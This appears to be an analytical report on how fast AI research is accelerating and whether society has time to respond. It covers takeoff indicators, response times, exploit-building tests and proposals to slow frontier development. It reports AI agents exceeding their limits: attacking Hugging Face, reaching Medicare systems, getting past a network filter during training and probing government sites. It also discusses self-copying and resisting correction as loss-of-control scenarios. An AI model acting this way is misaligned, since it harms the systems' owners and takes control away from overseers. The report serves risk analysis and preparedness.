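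At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6, so an improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. These later gains shrink toward zero and add up to about one and a half times the original improvement. AI could therefore more than double the effect of human research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

The gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% requirement is less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and the rest unchanged, the requirement would fall to about 7%, which even the 9% estimate would meet. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the requirement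 could be higher than 15%.

The value of b is probably rising too. Anthropic's staff reported a gain with the best internal model that was twice as large as the one others had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports measured research productivity accurately and the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, the gain per point would exceed 15%. Both conditions are uncertain, but a company could check the first with a controlled trial and the second with its own scores.

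The speed of AI progress alone doesn't show whether AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this process with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below one, the effect dies away. In the paper's model, the number can pass one before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below one. A company should use the measured pace to forecast its next AI model, whatever the cause of that pace, but the cause matters a great deal when forecasting later models.

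Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow or brief. AI may be best at improving programs whose results it can check quickly. If two parts of training each use half the computation and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further large gains must come from the other part. AI might also get much better at coding and mathematics without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. The risk of cyberattacks could still grow quickly, since exploits are easy to check too.

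*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, an online essay, sorts possible findings by how strongly they would suggest that software improvements alone could carry AI to superintelligence. Strong evidence would include progress that kept accelerating after chip supplies stopped keeping up, or a good trial that separated the effect of more labour from that of more compute. Important discoveries by universities with only a few chips would also count, since they would show that research doesn't depend on experiments that use a lot of compute. The author gives much less weight to large gains in coding, because choosing good research directions is likely to be the bottleneck once AI can do all the coding.

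A commenter objects that the decisive ability may be one that people have never been able to scale up, such as learning from far fewer experiments. In that case, measurements of human research would reveal little, and an AI's failure to start a takeoff would show only that its level of ability wasn't enough. The author replies that the first AIs to do research will probably resemble a large human workforce, so today's returns on research are still informative. That is plausible for the next year or two, the period most companies are trying to forecast.

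Companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would hardly help, then millions of AI systems doing research might soon run short of compute for experiments.

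### Signs in the wider economy

Economic statistics don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 US indicators that should rise if AI is about to cause explosive growth, including output, productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. The researchers fit a statistical model to each indicator's data up to 2019 and simulate the range expected if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a takeoff, and one at or above the 95% mark as strong evidence.

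Two of the 12 indicators now show strong evidence of a takeoff, three show mild evidence, and seven are neutral. If nothing had changed, two or three would probably reach the mild level by chance. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the stock of business assets. Both were rising long before today's AI, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which a takeoff would have to change, remains close to normal. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

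This method is sounder than a staff survey because the researchers state their rules and apply them to long-running statistics. But the results come late because the lab averages each indicator over a year. Six months after a sudden change, the average would show only about half of it. An AI company could also double the pace of its research without any visible effect on national output. Interest rates are a possible exception, since they could rise as soon as investors expected much faster growth, but they too are still in the neutral range.

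## Whether the interval is long enough to respond

Whether an interval is long enough depends on how long people take to respond to a danger:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

If this total is shorter than the interval, people have a chance to prevent the harm. For hacking, one interval to compare it with is the lag between open-weight models and the frontier, which AISI estimates at four to seven months. Events in 2026 provide some real figures for each part of the response.

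### Noticing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to OpenAI's technical report. That was slow for a company investigating its own test, but the developer in another incident that summer took longer. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Its developer learned of this in August, six to ten weeks later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

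Typical times may be longer than these two cases suggest, because nobody can count unnoticed incidents, and attacks with open-weight models are especially hard to trace.

Testing can reveal an ability before anyone misuses it. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. Cryptographers could therefore start responding while the attack was still useless to criminals.

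### Deciding

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical 25 days after saying it couldn't rule this out, but it paused some internal work with the model on the first of those days. A company willing to act on suspicion can thus do much of its deciding and acting at the same time.

Decisions that need several companies and a government take longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Seventeen days later, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Ya Libnan had found no new laws or real enforcement.

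Agreement on the goal did little to settle who should bear the burden. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had already complained about the speed of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

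### Acting

A company can stop its own work quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If those incidents prompted the pause, OpenAI took much longer than five days to respond.

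Some protections take time to build. In November Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers, and has dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Amodei says the delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

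Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products that autumn, so its customers would hardly have noticed the delay.

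### Repairing software

Even if a company pauses its own training, it can't install security updates on other people's computers. Developers of open-source software often publish corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated yet. Security researchers call the time between the correction and the update the patch gap. This gap used to be less dangerous because few people could turn a correction into an exploit.

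Anthropic tested whether AI can turn software fixes into working exploits. Claude Mythos Preview did so for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The longest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

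Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but by autumn a model that anyone could download had a similar skill. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public changes made to its code since that version's release. The model had to find the security fixes among those changes, choose flaws it could exploit, and combine them into a web page that would steal files from anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours.

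Six releases in 40 days is about one a week, so an attacker who started work when a correction appeared could often finish days before the next release. Many users would remain exposed even after that release, because security teams often have to test an update before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require them to take machines out of service.

Faster updates wouldn't have stopped these attacks completely. In each case GLM-5.3 also found and used an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox, the isolated part of the browser where web pages run. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, so careful engineering can still keep out a model of this kind, though perhaps not its successors.

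Defenders thus have two deadlines. They have months to prepare before attackers can download a model with the new skill. After that, each published correction must reach users before an attacker exploits the flaw it fixes, which might take two days. A software company that spends the months fixing old flaws but still takes weeks to deliver each new correction will have prepared for only the first deadline.

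### Passing a law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce it against general-purpose models from August 2026. That is more than five years, at least nine times the longest of AISI's estimates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal and legislators had to extend their draft to cover models like it. Now that the law exists, the Commission can also respond to a new danger without proposing another one.

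The table puts these examples side by side.

| Part of the response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 9 days |
| Noticing | A developer learns that its agent has accessed Medicare | 6–10 weeks |
| Deciding | Companies agree to a voluntary accord after Amodei's essay | 17 days |
| Deciding | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical | 25 days |
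| Acting | OpenAI pauses some training | 2 weeks |
| Acting | Anthropic delays pretraining to improve its protections | at least 6 weeks |
| Deciding and acting | The EU makes the AI Act enforceable against general-purpose models | more than 5 years |

Suppose a company noticed a problem in nine days, spent 25 days deciding what to do and needed six weeks to build protections. Its response would take 76 days, or about two and a half months, which is well under the four months at the low end of AISI's range. If it took as long to notice the problem as in the Medicare case, the total would be 111 to 141 days, which might exceed four months but would still fit within the seven at the high end. These totals are only illustrative because the examples come from different companies and problems, but they suggest that a company would gain most from noticing sooner. Passing a new law would take longer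 than the interval even if the process were sped up as much as is plausible.

### The case that there is enough time

The best-known argument for expecting enough time to respond is in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish what AI can do in a test from what people let it do. A model that can diagnose patients has little effect until hospitals buy it, change how doctors work and settle who is liable for its mistakes. Organisations adopt AI slowly in fields where errors are dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect its large effects to take decades. That would give people time to find and correct problems. They would rather counter misuse by strengthening attackers' targets than by relying on a model to refuse, since a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman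 or a fraudster.

Firefox is a good example of such strengthening. Its developers fixed 31 security flaws in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026). They found 271 of the 423 through early access to Mythos Preview. Most of the 271 were minor, and only three were important enough to get their own entry in the public register of known flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws cheap to find favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to profit from flaws that took experts months to find, but if AI can find all of these, developers can fix them before attackers find them. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't.

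Six months after that optimistic article, GLM-5.3 could break into Firefox. Firefox might have been much easier to attack without the repairs, so this doesn't refute Mozilla's long-run argument. But a few months' head start now seems unlikely to be enough, even for an organisation with expert staff and early access to the best model, and many organisations have neither.

Slow adoption also protects people better from some harms than from others. A hospital can refuse to let AI prescribe drugs until someone has tested it, but it can't stop a criminal from using AI to break into its network. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for accidents in legitimate use than for attacks. But even these accidents can harm organizations that didn't choose to use the AI involved. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, neither victim had decided to adopt the AI that got in.

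Lambert observed that little changed in the first month or so after GLM-5.3's release, which gives some support for optimism about attacks too, though Black October made him less confident. His evidence covers the harm that actually followed a release, which neither a test score nor a forecast can show. But it covers only one skill over a few months, and a rare but very severe attack could easily be missing from so short a record.

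### Toner's case for using the buffer

Toner agrees that society can adapt to misuse but doesn't assume it will do so by itself. She would use the months before an ability spreads for large projects. For hacking, these might include teaching the operators of power grids and other essential services what is coming, building the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

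Several of these projects would take longer than seven months. Toner proposes starting them as soon as tests show that an ability is close. Defenders could then use both the warning period and the lag. Eight months of warning and a four-month lag, for example, would give them a year. A reliable forecast could therefore help defenders more than a modest delay to open-weight releases.

She also describes how her approach could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Essential services might be very hard to reform. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and international conflict, she would be pessimistic about our chances. She still thinks it better to make the most of the available time than to try to permanently prevent dangerous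 abilities from spreading.

Toner limits this argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of control, because people have long experience of criminals getting more powerful tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation also depends on learning from the first failure, and an AI that resisted correction could prevent that.

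### If AI automates AI research

Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expect that people may have a year or less to respond once AI has automated AI research. Research could then speed up greatly while courts, legislatures and safety teams kept working at roughly their old pace. If research ran five times as fast, one year would bring five years of progress. The EU needed slightly more than five years to get from proposing the AI Act to enforcing it against general-purpose models.

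AI could also speed up part of the response. It already helps Mozilla find flaws, and AI companies hope it will help them solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. But a legislature still has to hear from the public and vote, and people may not want to rely on an AI's research into whether they can trust that AI.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The US lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown required, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that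 the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

Lifland's argument depends heavily on alignment being that difficult. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. The complaint is fair, but Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, because nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence and there is no past case from which to estimate how long it takes.

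### Proposals to lengthen the interval

If the response can't be made much faster, another option is to delay the danger. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argue that the world may need more time later, when each company and country will be under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. People who disagree about how close the danger is could still accept this proposal, provided the tools aren't too costly to build.

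On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks and submit to outside tests and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release and internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security research.

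Evaluators inside a company might notice problems sooner, and a waiting period would leave more time to decide and act. But the evaluators may see less than Amodei intends. Mowshowitz reports that companies that promised employee-like access haven't fully provided it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Lifland has estimated how much time the delays would provide. His two milestones are AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

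| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures are medians of very wide ranges. They are also based on the assumption that companies apply the wait throughout the takeoff and, for the longer wait, to every small improvement from January 2027. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model.

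By contrast, in Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and the company has better methods by the time it begins the run. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both can be right, since the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over its competitors and still give the rest of the world almost no extra time. Its main benefit would then be the better security and alignment work that Anthropic does in those six weeks.

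The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. The week before, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common limit based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the latest models score below 0.8.

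A shared number would be easier to negotiate over than a vague promise, but Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit. He also concedes that reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, and post-training produced much of the recent progress this way. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model, so the agreement would also need tests of what models can do.

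### The case against a general slowdown

President Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would help China. Asked about the companies' appeal in September, he replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest between the US and China and wants as little regulation as possible so that the US stays ahead. He has also claimed that the only safeguard the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*), but the argument about China doesn't depend on that claim.

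Amodei's own figures support the concern that waiting would erode the US lead over China. He says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a waiting period delayed US companies by 3.5 to 5 months and didn't affect Chinese ones, it would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on copying the outputs of American models, since slower American progress would then slow them too. Amodei would also protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. The US and China have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help each country notice dangers sooner but doesn't commit either to slowing down.

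David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that asked for them. He argues that large companies can easily afford audits and resident evaluators, while developers of many small, specialised models can't. Congress could largely avoid this problem by applying the rules only to frontier companies, as Amodei describes for the resident evaluators. But a law that exempted small developers might also exempt some dangerous open-weight models.

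Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The best argument for his position is that the company closest to a model can usually respond to a specific problem faster than a government can, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support this. But each company also decides for itself whether a problem is serious enough to justify a delay, and one company's restraint does little to reduce the danger from a competitor's model.

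The politics may be changing. In September Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive. The Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections. Those victories and growing public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair, has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. None of this has produced a binding limit yet.

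### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different harms in mind. Lambert mainly discusses criminals with open-weight models, while Lifland mainly discusses AI that escapes human control. A quiet year for cybercrime would support Lambert's view but give Lifland little reason to change his. Toner is fairly hopeful about misuse but much less hopeful about loss of control.

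They also assume different responses. Four months may be enough to fix a browser, but it is too short to reform the security of a country's power grid and far too short to pass a major law from scratch. If the necessary response is to solve alignment, nobody knows how long that would take. Anyone who says there is enough time should therefore specify which response they mean.

Faster AI research would affect the two harms differently. Suppose closed models would reach a dangerous hacking skill in 12 months and open-weight models in 18. If research at the closed companies doubles in speed and the open developers don't keep up, closed models will have the skill in six months and open-weight models still in 18. The adaptation buffer grows from six months to 12, but the companies have half as long to prepare for what their own models might do. Until open developers learn to copy the faster methods,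 acceleration could therefore slightly reduce the risk from criminals while greatly increasing the risk of losing control.

Better measurements could settle some of this. Companies can measure how quickly they detect incidents, and software developers can measure how long their users take to install an update. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is evidence against forecasts that assumed no acceleration. The estimate doesn't show how much faster research will get, or whether people can learn to control the result.

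### Preparing without a forecast

Governments can do some useful work before anyone settles these questions. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of ranking dangers by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register. The resulting plans didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they worked badly against COVID-19. The national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude many dangers from advanced AI.

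Mengesha and colleagues would start instead with what a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from a company's computers to rented ones. Officials can ask today who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let them order the machines shut down. They don't need to know when this might happen or how likely it is. Each answer they write down in advance shortens the time they would need to notice the copying or decide how to respond.

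The authors collect varied scenarios for each of four dangers, to avoid planning for only one scenario: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and the concentration of power in a few hands. For each scenario, they rate whether a government would need a particular ability and whether it could use that ability in time without preparing beforehand. In a trial, they judged that it couldn't do so in the vast majority of cases. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise against biological attacks and cyberattacks than against the other two dangers.

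Loss of control also left the least room for a missing ability. Some of its scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time. The trial covered 13 of 65 abilities, and at most two people rated each, so the authors treat the results as tentative. A larger panel could change the rankings, but officials can already use the method to find missing powers and unclear responsibilities.

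Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review of AGI forecasts. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they recommend treating the early arrival of AGI the same way. They also recommend that governments choose in advance which findings would make them revisit their plans. One suggested trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, its research had already passed that mark in August if "substantially" means doing large parts of a task under close direction, but not if it means leading the task. A government that uses this trigger should therefore define "substantially" in advance.

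If the shortest forecasts are right, some preparations would come too late. Several leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the institution-building they recommend might not be finished in that time. They take this as a reason to begin at once. The quickest steps are to name the officials who would be in charge, give them the powers they would need, and rehearse the first few days.
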